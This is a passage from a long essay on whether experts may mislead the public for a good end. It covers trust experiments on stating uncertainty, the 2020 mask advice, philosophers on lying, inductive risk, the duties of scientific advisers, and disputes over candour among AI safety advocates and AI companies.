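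Three more online experiments varied the wording and the subject. The pooled results below compare each format with a figure given alone. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
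| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range hardly reduced trust in the source, while a vague sentence reduced it more. This suggests that a physicist would lose less trust by saying "ten per cent" than by saying "remote possibility", as Fermi did in 1939. The fourth experiment used figures on migration to Britain, a contentious subject. Opponents of immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the added uncertainty much as everyone else did.

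In the second experiment the researchers also halved or doubled the range, but this did not significantly change how uncertain participants thought the number was. Participants noticed the range but apparently could not tell whether it was wide. An expert who says "between 5 and 50 years" may therefore leave much the same impression as one who says "between 20 and 30", unless she explains what the width means.

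In the fifth experiment, in October 2019, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and others added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not significantly affect trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

These results are reassuring, but they concern official statistics about the present, issued by people with no obvious stake in the answer. A forecast about a weapon may come from someone who wants it built, and listeners might see a wide range as a way to avoid blame. The participants also gave their ratings immediately, before they could learn that a figure had been wrong.

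Two experiments on COVID-19 vaccines included that later step. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read a confident statement that it was 60% effective. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. The two groups trusted the representative equally. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the confident statement.

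The true figure lay outside the range, so the cautious representative was also wrong, but still lost less trust. However, besides giving no range, the confident representative promised that the vaccine would "significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one only hoped it would. Some participants may have been reacting to the broken promise rather than to the missing range.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns removed this ambiguity in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* by varying only whether an estimate came with a range. Their 2,165 British participants read estimates of how safe or effective a hypothetical vaccine was. Adding a range did not significantly reduce belief in the estimate or willingness to take the vaccine. When participants then saw worse figures that were still within the range, those who had been shown the range reacted less strongly. The experiment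 measured confidence in the vaccine rather than in the officials, so it supports Batteux and colleagues only indirectly.

In all of these experiments, the expert was at worst overconfident. But a confident claim that turns out to be wrong can look like a lie to someone who cannot see what the expert believed. An expert who expects to be wrong fairly often can therefore protect herself from false accusations of lying by giving a range in advance.

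### Bad news and vague reassurance

Uncertainty is easier to admit than a known fault. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021), more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either open or vague descriptions of a vaccine. In examples of the wording from Stedtnitz and colleagues, an open but negative message might admit that the vaccine was less effective than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" with "acceptable" side effects.

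Openly sharing bad news about the vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories, so an official who used it to protect vaccination would have lost trust for no gain.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% felt that the statements lacked key information, and about 91% said they were hard to understand. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who dislike a vaccine for other reasons may also find fault with whoever recommends it.

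The philosopher of science Byron Hyde is less optimistic about candour, arguing in *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science* (2025) that some forms of openness reduce trust. According to Bangor University's *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds*, openness about good news increases trust, but openness about bad news, such as a conflict of interest, lowers it. An institution that cared only about trust would therefore always report good news, lying if necessary.

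In *Lying increases trust in science* (2025), the paper behind both accounts, Hyde says that lying is currently the best way to increase trust, but he calls this a problem and does not recommend lying. He blames the public's idealised picture of science, since people who think scientists are infallible will take any admitted failure as a scandal. He proposes teaching people that science goes wrong, so that honest reports of failure no longer shock them.

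Petersen and colleagues found the opposite, that bad news raised trust. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because they tested bad news about a product, while a conflict of interest is bad news about the scientists. Admitting that a vaccine is mediocre makes an official seem honest, but listeners who learn from a scientist that a manufacturer pays her have a reason to doubt everything else she says.

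Hyde's conclusion also depends on nobody finding out, because a lie preserves trust only until someone exposes it. Batteux and colleagues found that even an overconfident claim can reduce trust more than a cautious one when new information contradicts it. An institution that publishes only good news may also lose the trust of anyone who notices the pattern.

Disclosure is also only one form of openness. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025) distinguishes disclosing information from making it publicly accessible, and both from letting the public criticise and punish. A manufacturer that publishes a favourable summary of its tests has disclosed something, but it gives listeners a reason to believe the summary if it also releases the data and accepts penalties for false claims. All these forms can backfire in different ways, but only the more demanding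 ones turn bare assertions into something closer to evidence.

Experts can also misuse uncertainty. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its message on vaccines and autism to emphasise that nobody could rule out a connection. The University of Erfurt, which helped study the change, states that the scientific consensus is clear and that vaccines have no causal or statistical link to autism. LISAvienna reports that 2,989 American adults took part in the study. Those who read the new message thought side effects more likely, were less willing to get vaccinated, and trusted health authorities less.

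The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) presents this as evidence that small changes in language can have serious effects. The CDC's new message suggested far more doubt than the research supports, whereas van der Bles and colleagues told readers about uncertainty the statisticians really had, so the finding does not show that candour backfires. Because nobody can prove that a connection is impossible, "cannot rule it out" is literally true, which makes the phrase useful for paltering (misleading people with true statements).

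### The advice on masks in 2020

The early advice on masks in the COVID-19 pandemic is the best-known recent case in which people suspected officials of misstating a technical fact for a good cause. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus, and that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. On 8 March Fauci said on CBS's *60 Minutes* that there was no reason for people to walk around with a mask. He allowed that a mask might block a droplet, and agreed that heavy buying could cause a shortage for people who needed masks.

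On 3 April the CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public. In June Fauci told TheStreet, a financial news site, that public health experts had been worried in the early months because medical masks were in very short supply. Critics took this as an admission that he had lied to protect the supply.

Judging that accusation requires separating what the officials believed about masks from what they wanted to protect. They said at the time that they wanted to protect the supply for hospitals. A private email, which journalists obtained in 2021, is evidence of what Fauci believed. On 5 February he replied to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary who was about to travel, that masks were mainly for infected people, that a typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out the virus, and that he did not recommend wearing one. He had no need to protect hospital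 supplies from one traveller, and his advice to her matched what he told the public a month later.

So Fauci's private statements matched his public ones, and the June interview was not clearly an admission that he had misstated his view. He had explained why the supply mattered, but he could also have believed that masks did little for healthy people. Adams later said that his advice, too, had reflected the evidence available at the time.

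The stronger criticism is that officials expressed too much confidence. Before 2020 there had been few good trials of masks in everyday life, and most had studied other infections and given unclear results. Officials could honestly have said that nobody had shown that masks protected the public. By calling masks "not effective", they treated a lack of evidence as evidence that masks do not work. They may have made this mistake more easily because they wanted to save masks for hospitals, perhaps without noticing that influence, much as debaters came to believe the side they had been assigned.

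The two halves of Adams's message also seemed to conflict. People asked why nurses needed masks if masks did not work. It was sensible for nurses to wear them because they spent hours close to sick patients and had training and better-fitting masks. But a short message had no room for this explanation, and a reader who noticed the conflict could reasonably suspect that the shortage was the real reason for the advice.

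The CDC's reversal on masks in April does not show whether officials had earlier been following the evidence or protecting supplies, because people who believed either explanation could have predicted it. By then there was more evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which strengthened the case for everyone covering their face. The CDC also recommended cloth coverings, which hospitals did not need.

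The episode's effect on trust is also hard to measure. Polls in 2020 showed trust in Fauci falling sharply among Republicans but holding up among Democrats. Both groups had heard the same advice and its reversal, so the reversal alone cannot explain the difference. By the summer, masks had become a sign of party loyalty, and President Trump was openly criticising Fauci.

In cheap-talk terms, people who thought officials had misled them about masks raised their estimate of the officials' bias. They then had reason to discount later advice on vaccines or schools, even when the officials said exactly what they believed.

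### Advocates and alarming headlines

Scientists who campaign for a policy reveal what they want, but they don't necessarily lose credibility by doing so. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* describes the experiment, and Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* puts the sample at 1,235. Wilson kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or made one specific recommendation. He lost some only when he supported building new nuclear power plants.

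This suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. Oppenheimer's security board took his moral opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a reason to doubt his technical advice, but most of Kotcher's participants apparently did not reason this way. However, they read only one post by a stranger, Wilson, who was open about his aims. The experiment did not test how they would react if they learned that he had adjusted his facts to suit the policy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes a commentary by the climate scientist Simon Donner, who warned that the findings were not "a green light" for scientists to speak without considering the repercussions.

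Exaggerated warnings may also draw attention away from more ordinary problems. Critics of talk about human extinction from AI often argue that it distracts people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

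The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read them thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. People thought present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

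The results are evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget nearer problems. Such headlines could still distract government, because a committee with time for one hearing may have to choose between two subjects, while the participants could worry about both. The experiments also tested only one set of headlines, and years of coverage might have different effects.

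Five headlines were enough to raise participants' estimates of what AI could do, which may encourage an expert who wants to raise alarm. Participants had no easy way to tell whether the headlines were accurate, so an exaggerated warning would probably have raised their estimates too, at least until someone contradicted it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The largest recent survey does not support the common claim that public trust in scientists has collapsed. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 71,922 people surveyed between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. People rated scientists highest for competence (4.02) and lower for integrity (3.58) and openness to other people's views (3.33). Of the respondents, 57%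 thought most scientists were honest, 11% thought they were dishonest, and 31% chose the middle of the scale.

So people doubt scientists' honesty or openness more often than their ability. This matters for feasibility claims because an expert can know what a weapon would do and not say so. The survey also asked what scientists should work on, and defence and military technology came last among four goals. People tended to think that scientists gave it more priority than they should, and those who thought so trusted scientists less. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies.

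The survey asked about scientists in general, and its definition included historians and psychologists as well as physicists. Someone who trusts a local doctor may not trust a weapons designer or a company's chief engineer. Recruiting online also left out many people in poorer countries.

Cologna and colleagues note that trust is not always warranted. Trust is the listener's attitude, while trustworthiness depends on the speaker's honesty and competence. Suppose that two experts in ten misstate what they believe. A listener who trusts all ten will sometimes act on a lie, and one who trusts none will ignore eight honest people. A listener who has worked out which two to ignore is better off than either, although she trusts the experts less on average than when she believed them all. A fall in trust after a lie is exposed may therefore be healthy if it is confined to the liar, but harmful if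 it spreads to honest colleagues.

Average trust scores cannot distinguish these outcomes. In the experiments, too, a message that raises trust does not necessarily help the listener. If vague reassurance had worked, people would have trusted officials more while knowing less. A better test would measure whether listeners believe accurate experts more than inaccurate ones, and whether a way of speaking helps them tell the two apart.

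None of these studies measured how much participants believed an expert's next claim, or a colleague's, after they learned that the expert had knowingly misstated what a dangerous technology could do. Batteux and colleagues came closest, but the official in their study had not lied, and participants answered within a single session. The studies therefore cannot show how long distrust lasts after an exposed lie, or whether people forgive an exaggerated warning more easily than a false reassurance.

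They also recruited members of the public, whereas many of the experts accused of misleading people about weapons were advising officials. Truman, Speer and Nitze each heard from a few specialists, often in secret, and could question them or ask for a second opinion. Such officials may be more alert to bias than someone reading a headline. Batzel assumed that Keyworth would discount Teller's optimism, but nobody measured whether Keyworth did.

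## Whether experts may ever mislead for a good end

An expert may think a lie is worth telling, even knowing it would damage trust if discovered, because the truth could help someone commit mass murder. Philosophers have argued about such lies for centuries. Scientists have more often argued about milder conduct, such as leaving out doubts to win public support or keeping quiet while officials misstate the advice scientists gave them.

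### When a lie might be the lesser evil

Suppose a German physicist in 1942 privately believes that his country could build an atomic bomb within two years, and the armaments minister asks him how long it would take. This is the best case for lying, though there is no good evidence that Heisenberg was ever in this position. A truthful answer might give Hitler the bomb. Refusing to answer would suggest that the bomb was possible, as the missing American papers did to Flerov. If the physicist says twenty years, he deceives a government that is murdering millions of people and has no claim on his help.

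A similar argument applies to arms races. If two countries would each build a weapon only because they fear the other will, an expert might prevent the race by falsely convincing both that the weapon cannot work. This lie is harder to defend, because it deceives governments that may be decent, and harder to maintain, because each country has its own physicists.

People who defend lying for a good end usually require that the harm be very great, that the lie be likely to prevent it, and that no honest course would do as well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was more permissive about secrecy, arguing in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, because other people would do harm by imitating them. On that view, an expert could rightly tell a lie that she could not defend in public.

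### Kant, Bok and the public's decision

Immanuel Kant rejected lying even to save a friend's life. In a 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, he imagined a murderer who asks whether the friend he is hunting is in your house. Kant held that you must tell the truth if you cannot avoid answering. He argued that a lie wrongs people in general, even when it harms no particular person, because it weakens the trust on which all agreements depend. The liar also cannot control what happens next. If you say that your friend has gone out, and he has just slipped out unnoticed, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street. Kant thought you would then share the blame for his death. Similarly, a physicist who lies to talk a regime out of building an atomic bomb might lead it to spend the money on nerve gas.

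Few philosophers accept Kant's verdict on the murderer. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that the lie passes one of Kant's own tests, which is whether a way of acting would still work if everyone adopted it. The murderer hides his purpose and assumes you don't know it, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. This argument gives less support to a lie by the German physicist. The minister makes no secret of what he wants, so if physicists always lied to tyrants about weapons, tyrants would stop believing them.

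Sissela Bok took a position between these extremes in *Lying* (1978). She held that lying, unlike telling the truth, needs a justification. Would-be liars should first look for an honest alternative, then ask whether reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive, could accept their reasons if given openly. They can't rely on their own conscience, because liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage. Bok thought a society could openly debate a deceptive practice, such as the use of unmarked police cars, and then allow it, without anyone having to announce a particular lie in advance.

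The German physicist would pass this test with almost any audience outside the regime, but a biologist who triples her estimate of a danger to get a law passed would fail it. Legislators would not agree to let experts exaggerate to them, and if they knew it was happening, they would divide every estimate by three. Sidgwick would say that this is why she should keep the exaggeration secret. In Bok's view, if an expert must hide her reasons from the people she claims to serve, those reasons are probably bad.

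A democratic objection also applies, even if the lie does good. In *Public Interest Science* (1972), the physicists von Hippel and Primack argued that the final responsibility in a democracy belongs to the individual citizen, and that denying citizens the information they need to defend their health and welfare deprives them of the rights of citizenship. A forum post, *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world*, makes the related point that a lie may help your friend get what he wants, but would have kept him from getting something else if he had wanted that instead.

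In 1949, Oppenheimer's committee told Truman that it opposed the hydrogen bomb but that the bomb would probably work. This left the decision to Truman, who overruled the committee. If it had called the bomb impossible, Truman would still have signed an order, but the committee would have made the decision. Its members knew far more physics than he did, but they had no better claim to decide what risks the country should run. A defender of lying can answer that governments sometimes choose terribly and that nobody is obliged to help them. That argument is convincing about Hitler, but as a general rule it would let any sufficiently confident expert overrule any election.

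### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Kant's duty covered only what people say, so an expert who stays silent does not break it. The physicists who kept the graphite measurement out of print in 1940 made no false claim. But experts can still mislead in many ways without saying anything false. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* observes that people who say only true things still tend to choose the truths that make them look good.

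Stephen Schneider, one of the scientists behind the milder "nuclear fall" results, described this temptation in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He said scientists had to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But as human beings they also wanted a better world, which for him and his colleagues meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. That required public support, which in turn required media coverage, so they had to offer "scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

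Critics rarely quoted the last sentence of Schneider's remark. The economist Simon (1996), in *Resources and Population*, used the remark against environmentalists in the American Physical Society's newsletter. The printed version misquoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", and Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to press. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him, because it left out his final line and the phrase "double ethical bind". He said he had been complaining that the news business gives nobody time for all the caveats or plausible threats. He advised using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing longer articles and books for people who want the details. Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) found another hostile version,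 which joined fragments of the remark and presented them as a defence of distorting evidence.

Schneider's full remark does not defend lying, but following it can still mislead people. Those who hear a frightening scenario without the doubts will think the scientist is surer than she is, even if she explains the doubts in a book they never open. Schneider hoped to be both effective and honest but did not say which to choose when a scientist cannot be both. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication*, argues that the bind arises only for scientists who try to influence policy, not for those who just explain a new result to a reporter. She is probably right, but we can hardly expect a scientist who finds a serious danger to be indifferent to what people do about it.

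Schneider later distinguished more clearly between describing a risk and judging whether to accept it. In a television discussion shortly before his death in 2010, he said it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones. He also said that he would not take a 10% risk with the planet's life support system, but he labelled this as his personal value, so listeners could accept his odds without sharing his caution.

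Simon knew of no evidence that false warnings of doom do more good than harm, and without such evidence he preferred the truth. This argument against exaggeration does not depend on the misquotation, and anyone who defends overstatement as useful needs to answer it.

### Whether scientists owe the public openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He worries that many people wrongly expect scientists to agree and to follow fixed rules, so when they see ordinary disputes and judgement calls, they may stop believing sound results. Something like this happened in 2009, when hackers released private emails between climate scientists. John concludes that openness can leave the public with fewer true beliefs.

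Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting lies to sustain public trust, and rejects that view. The case for privacy is much stronger than the case for lying, since a scientist can keep her emails private without saying anything false. John's argument also depends on a prediction about how people react to candour, and the experiments on uncertainty suggest that they often react fairly well. *Lying increases trust in science* proposes correcting the public's false picture of science instead of protecting it.

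Moore (2018) answers John with a 1961 survey of American doctors, in which about 90% said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, almost all the doctors preferred to tell. The earlier doctors had meant well but misjudged what their patients could bear. Moore argues that experts often distrust lay people, and that this matters at least as much as lay people's distrust of experts.

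### How much evidence to demand

Experts can properly let the stakes affect their advice without deceiving anyone. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

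Philosophers call the chance of a wrong conclusion inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued that the evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rabi had made the same point in 1939, when he accepted Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction but would not call it remote, since people might die of it.

Suppose wrongly approving a reactor would do 99 times as much harm as needlessly delaying it. If p is the probability that the reactor is dangerous, the expected harm is 99p from approval and 1 − p from delay. Approval is better only when 99p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1 in 100. An engineer who puts p at 5% should therefore advise against approval, even though she thinks the reactor is very probably safe.

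Heather Douglas, one of the best-known modern defenders of this argument, limits it in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She holds that an expert may consider the consequences of error when deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, but may not treat her own wishes as evidence. For example, an expert who dreads a weapon has a reason to recheck the calculations, but should not conclude from her dread that they are wrong.

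The main objection comes from Richard Jeffrey, who thought scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. Isaac Levi added that values bear on how to act, not on what to believe. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas and others have refuted neither of them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers, at least, cannot avoid value judgments. An adviser may have to report a complicated state of belief as either "likely" or "unlikely", and when neither fits, she has to consider which error would be worse.

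Jeffrey's advice still shows where the licence ends. The stakes may change the level of risk an expert will accept, but they should not change the probability she reports. Here is what the engineer who believes in a 5% danger might say:

| Her statement | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
| "The risk is about 5%, and I would not accept more than 1%." | Yes. Listeners can dispute the limit without doubting the estimate. |
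| "Nobody has shown that it is safe enough." | True, but misleading if she knows that people will hear "it is probably dangerous". |
| "It will probably fail." | No. This is overstatement. |
| "There is no danger." | No. This is understatement. |

Experts can abuse this licence without misreporting any probability. If an engineer requires 99% confidence to call a rival's reactor safe but only 80% to call her employer's safe, the danger to the public cannot explain the difference.

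### What advisers owe

A scientist who advises a government has duties that other scientists lack, because officials can use her name to support claims she never made. Von Hippel and Primack found that advisers usually stayed silent when they knew officials were misleading the public. Some feared that they would lose their influence and achieve nothing by speaking out. Others thought that only the elected president should answer for policy. Von Hippel and Primack told the first group not to confuse prestige with influence. They called the second group's excuse an "elected dictatorship" theory of government, which ignores Congress and the courts.

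In one case that von Hippel and Primack describe, a National Academy of Sciences panel studied the sonic booms that supersonic airliners would cause. Its report led to a New York Times headline saying the damage was very small. The panel had meant that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. Von Hippel and Primack estimated that 400 aircraft flying over the country would cause about a billion dollars in damage a year. Panel members and academy officials resisted issuing a clarification. After academy members petitioned, one finally appeared in the academy's newsletter, but no newspaper covered it.

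An adviser can correct the record without betraying secrets. Richard Garwin led a confidential review of the American supersonic airliner for President Nixon, then criticised the aircraft before Congress, using only public sources. He compared himself to a lawyer who serves several clients and does not use one client's information to help another. Drell and Goldberger similarly corrected the record when they denied that their report supported the Safeguard missile defence.

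However, the advisers who feared losing influence had reason to. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, writes that Nixon dismantled the whole presidential advisory system after a few advisers publicly opposed his projects. Later administrations often wanted advisers to rubber-stamp their decisions. The advisers' public candour had therefore deprived future presidents of some independent private advice. But if advisers can keep their positions only by letting officials misquote them, Congress and the public would be better off knowing that.

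Von Hippel and Primack were just as strict with scientists who campaign from outside. They wanted public statements to be as accurate as scientific papers. Besides the usual concern that a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, they worried that people would believe it and that it would stampede the country into doing something foolish.

An adviser who cannot correct a programme can leave it. George Kistiakowsky opposed the Vietnam War but helped to design an electronic barrier that he hoped would calm the fighting. He resigned quietly when military leaders used the work to escalate it instead. In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, joined a panel on computing for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned that June, as publicly as he could, and enclosed eight short essays explaining why nobody could ever trust the software. Programmers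 would have to write it without knowing what enemy missiles and decoys would do, nobody could test it in realistic conditions, and it would have to work the first time.

Parnas had worked for the military for years and accepted weapons research, but he objected to taking money for a system he believed could not do what the president had promised. Colleagues told him that the government would spend the money anyway and that it could at least support good research. He thought this was no excuse, because the panel's existence helped persuade the public that the promise was realistic.

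That December, the remaining panel members reported that suitable software was feasible if designers avoided tight central control. They may have believed it, and the panel had lost its sharpest critic when Parnas left. But Parnas had given a technical argument that anyone could check, whereas Woodruff, who resigned from his X-ray laser post the same year, had never got his corrections to some of the officials who needed them.

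### The candour dispute among AI safety advocates

People who think advanced AI could kill everyone disagree about how plainly to say so. In the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, accused colleagues of privately wanting to stop progress towards AI that matches human abilities while publicly supporting "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building more powerful models with safeguards. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, and that it hurt those who spoke openly, because politicians and others could dismiss them as a minority.

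A commenter answered that most people would call this misleading, not lying. Someone who prefers a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all she can get, as long as she does not hide her preference. A commenter replying to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* wrote that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Someone who believes this can support such policies without hiding anything. The accusation applies only to people who privately disagree with the impression they give, and outsiders cannot tell how many such people there are.

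*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and a former Conjecture employee, discusses when advocates may conceal their beliefs. Habryka sympathises with advocates who skip a long explanation of extinction when talking to newcomers, but he objects when they hide their beliefs from people who ask. His example is a witness who said "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely and how soon an AI apocalypse was. That answer may have been sincere, since few people do know. Habryka would allow organised concealment under a Nazi or Soviet government, but not merely because officials might hold a concern that the advocate considers mistaken. He fears that officials who discovered the concealment might never trust the group again.

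His colleague had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after a mention of extinction. But she disliked people saying there was "some chance of catastrophe" when they thought it overwhelmingly likely. The phrase is literally true but misleading, which makes it a clear case of paltering.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that softening the message doesn't even work. He describes a dinner at which he urged other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks people notice when advocates hold back, for example when they believe everyone may die but support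 a bill that mostly requires annual safety reports.

That bill was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had wanted it to address extinction openly. A friend who helped draft it thought it failed because it was already slightly too controversial. Soares admits that the veto fits both views. His newer evidence is the praise for his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including strong endorsements from five of the seven national security professionals he approached. The praise shows that some serious people will listen to a blunt argument, but endorsing a book is much easier than passing a law.

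In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass. He also thought speakers should not treat a claim as obvious when their listeners find it contentious. Another commenter put the risk nearer 25% and feared a badly designed halt could make matters worse, so he could not honestly just say "stop". A former worker at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, said the group had tried the indirect approach of seeking allies through other complaints about AI, such as copyright, but a Facebook group of 80,000 artists produced no recruits.

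In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (February 2026), Gabriel Alfour, the "Gabe" of the 2023 essay, reported that his group, ControlAI, had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction and that 112 had backed its campaign. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among these supporters, and doubted that any had made the subject a priority. Habryka then called ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. Bluntness did not make lawmakers refuse to listen, as some advocates had feared, but nobody has shown that it produces better laws than moderation.

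### Where the positions part

A well-meant lie depends on the expert being right, because it stops other people from correcting her. In 1974 Berg and his fellow signers sincerely feared recombinant DNA, and they knew the techniques as well as anyone. If they had claimed to be certain of disaster and won a permanent ban, they would have prevented the work that led to human insulin made by bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982. Because they called only for a pause to assess the hazards, they and others could change course when infectious disease specialists disagreed. The German physicist, by contrast, needs much less foresight to conclude that Hitler should not have an atomic bomb.

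It also matters who believes the lie. When the FBI and the US Army sent Soviet intelligence false reports about American biological weapons, they were deceiving an adversary, which many people would accept. But the reports contradicted a true public statement by President Nixon. Even if the deception did no harm, it exposed his government to a risk that it had not chosen and did not know about.

Defenders of lying tend to assume that nobody will find out. The plan to fake a missile interception over the Pacific stayed secret for about nine years, until former officials talked to a newspaper. By then the plan had mainly harmed the programme itself, because people suspected that its one real success was a fake. Unlike a wartime lie, which has to last only until the war ends, a lie told to prevent a weapon by calling it impossible has to go undetected for as long as anyone might build one. Any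 new physicist who checks the calculation could expose it.

Finally, other experts may copy the practice. A transport planner who lowers a cost estimate to get a useful bridge approved may do some good. But planners with worse bridges can do the same, and honest planners lose their funding unless they join in. Once everyone lowers their estimates, officials can no longer tell which bridge is worth building, and the planner with the useful one loses her advantage. This is close to Kant's fear, since the planners' lies worked only while most people were telling the truth. It is a strong reason not to deceive one's own government or the public. It hardly applies to the physicist in Berlin, because nobody but the dictators would suffer if they stopped believing their scientists.

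## What AI developers and their critics have claimed

An AI company addresses customers, investors and regulators all at once, whereas a physicist who lied to Hitler's armaments minister would have had a single listener. When the company's chief executive says that its product might be catastrophic, people therefore argue about which audience the message is for. Critics have accused AI companies of three of the four types of strategic misstatement. Some say the companies overstate the danger to make sales or win rules that suit them. Others say they invent a race with foreign rivals to get government money, or that they and their investors play down problems to avoid regulation.

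### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text. It published a weaker version and held back the full one because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news articles and automated spam. Headlines reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of courting publicity. The timing made the accusation seem more plausible, because OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the next month and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July.

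OpenAI released stronger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, but OpenAI never claimed to be sure it was dangerous. In its original announcement, OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce it. Two recent graduates did so that August.

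Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who helped write the GPT-2 paper and later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, may have been at least as worried in private as OpenAI was in public. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes him during his time at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Alexander was, however, defending Amodei against a charge of cynicism.

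### The call to slow down in 2026

By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that each company called for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed for a listing within the same fortnight.

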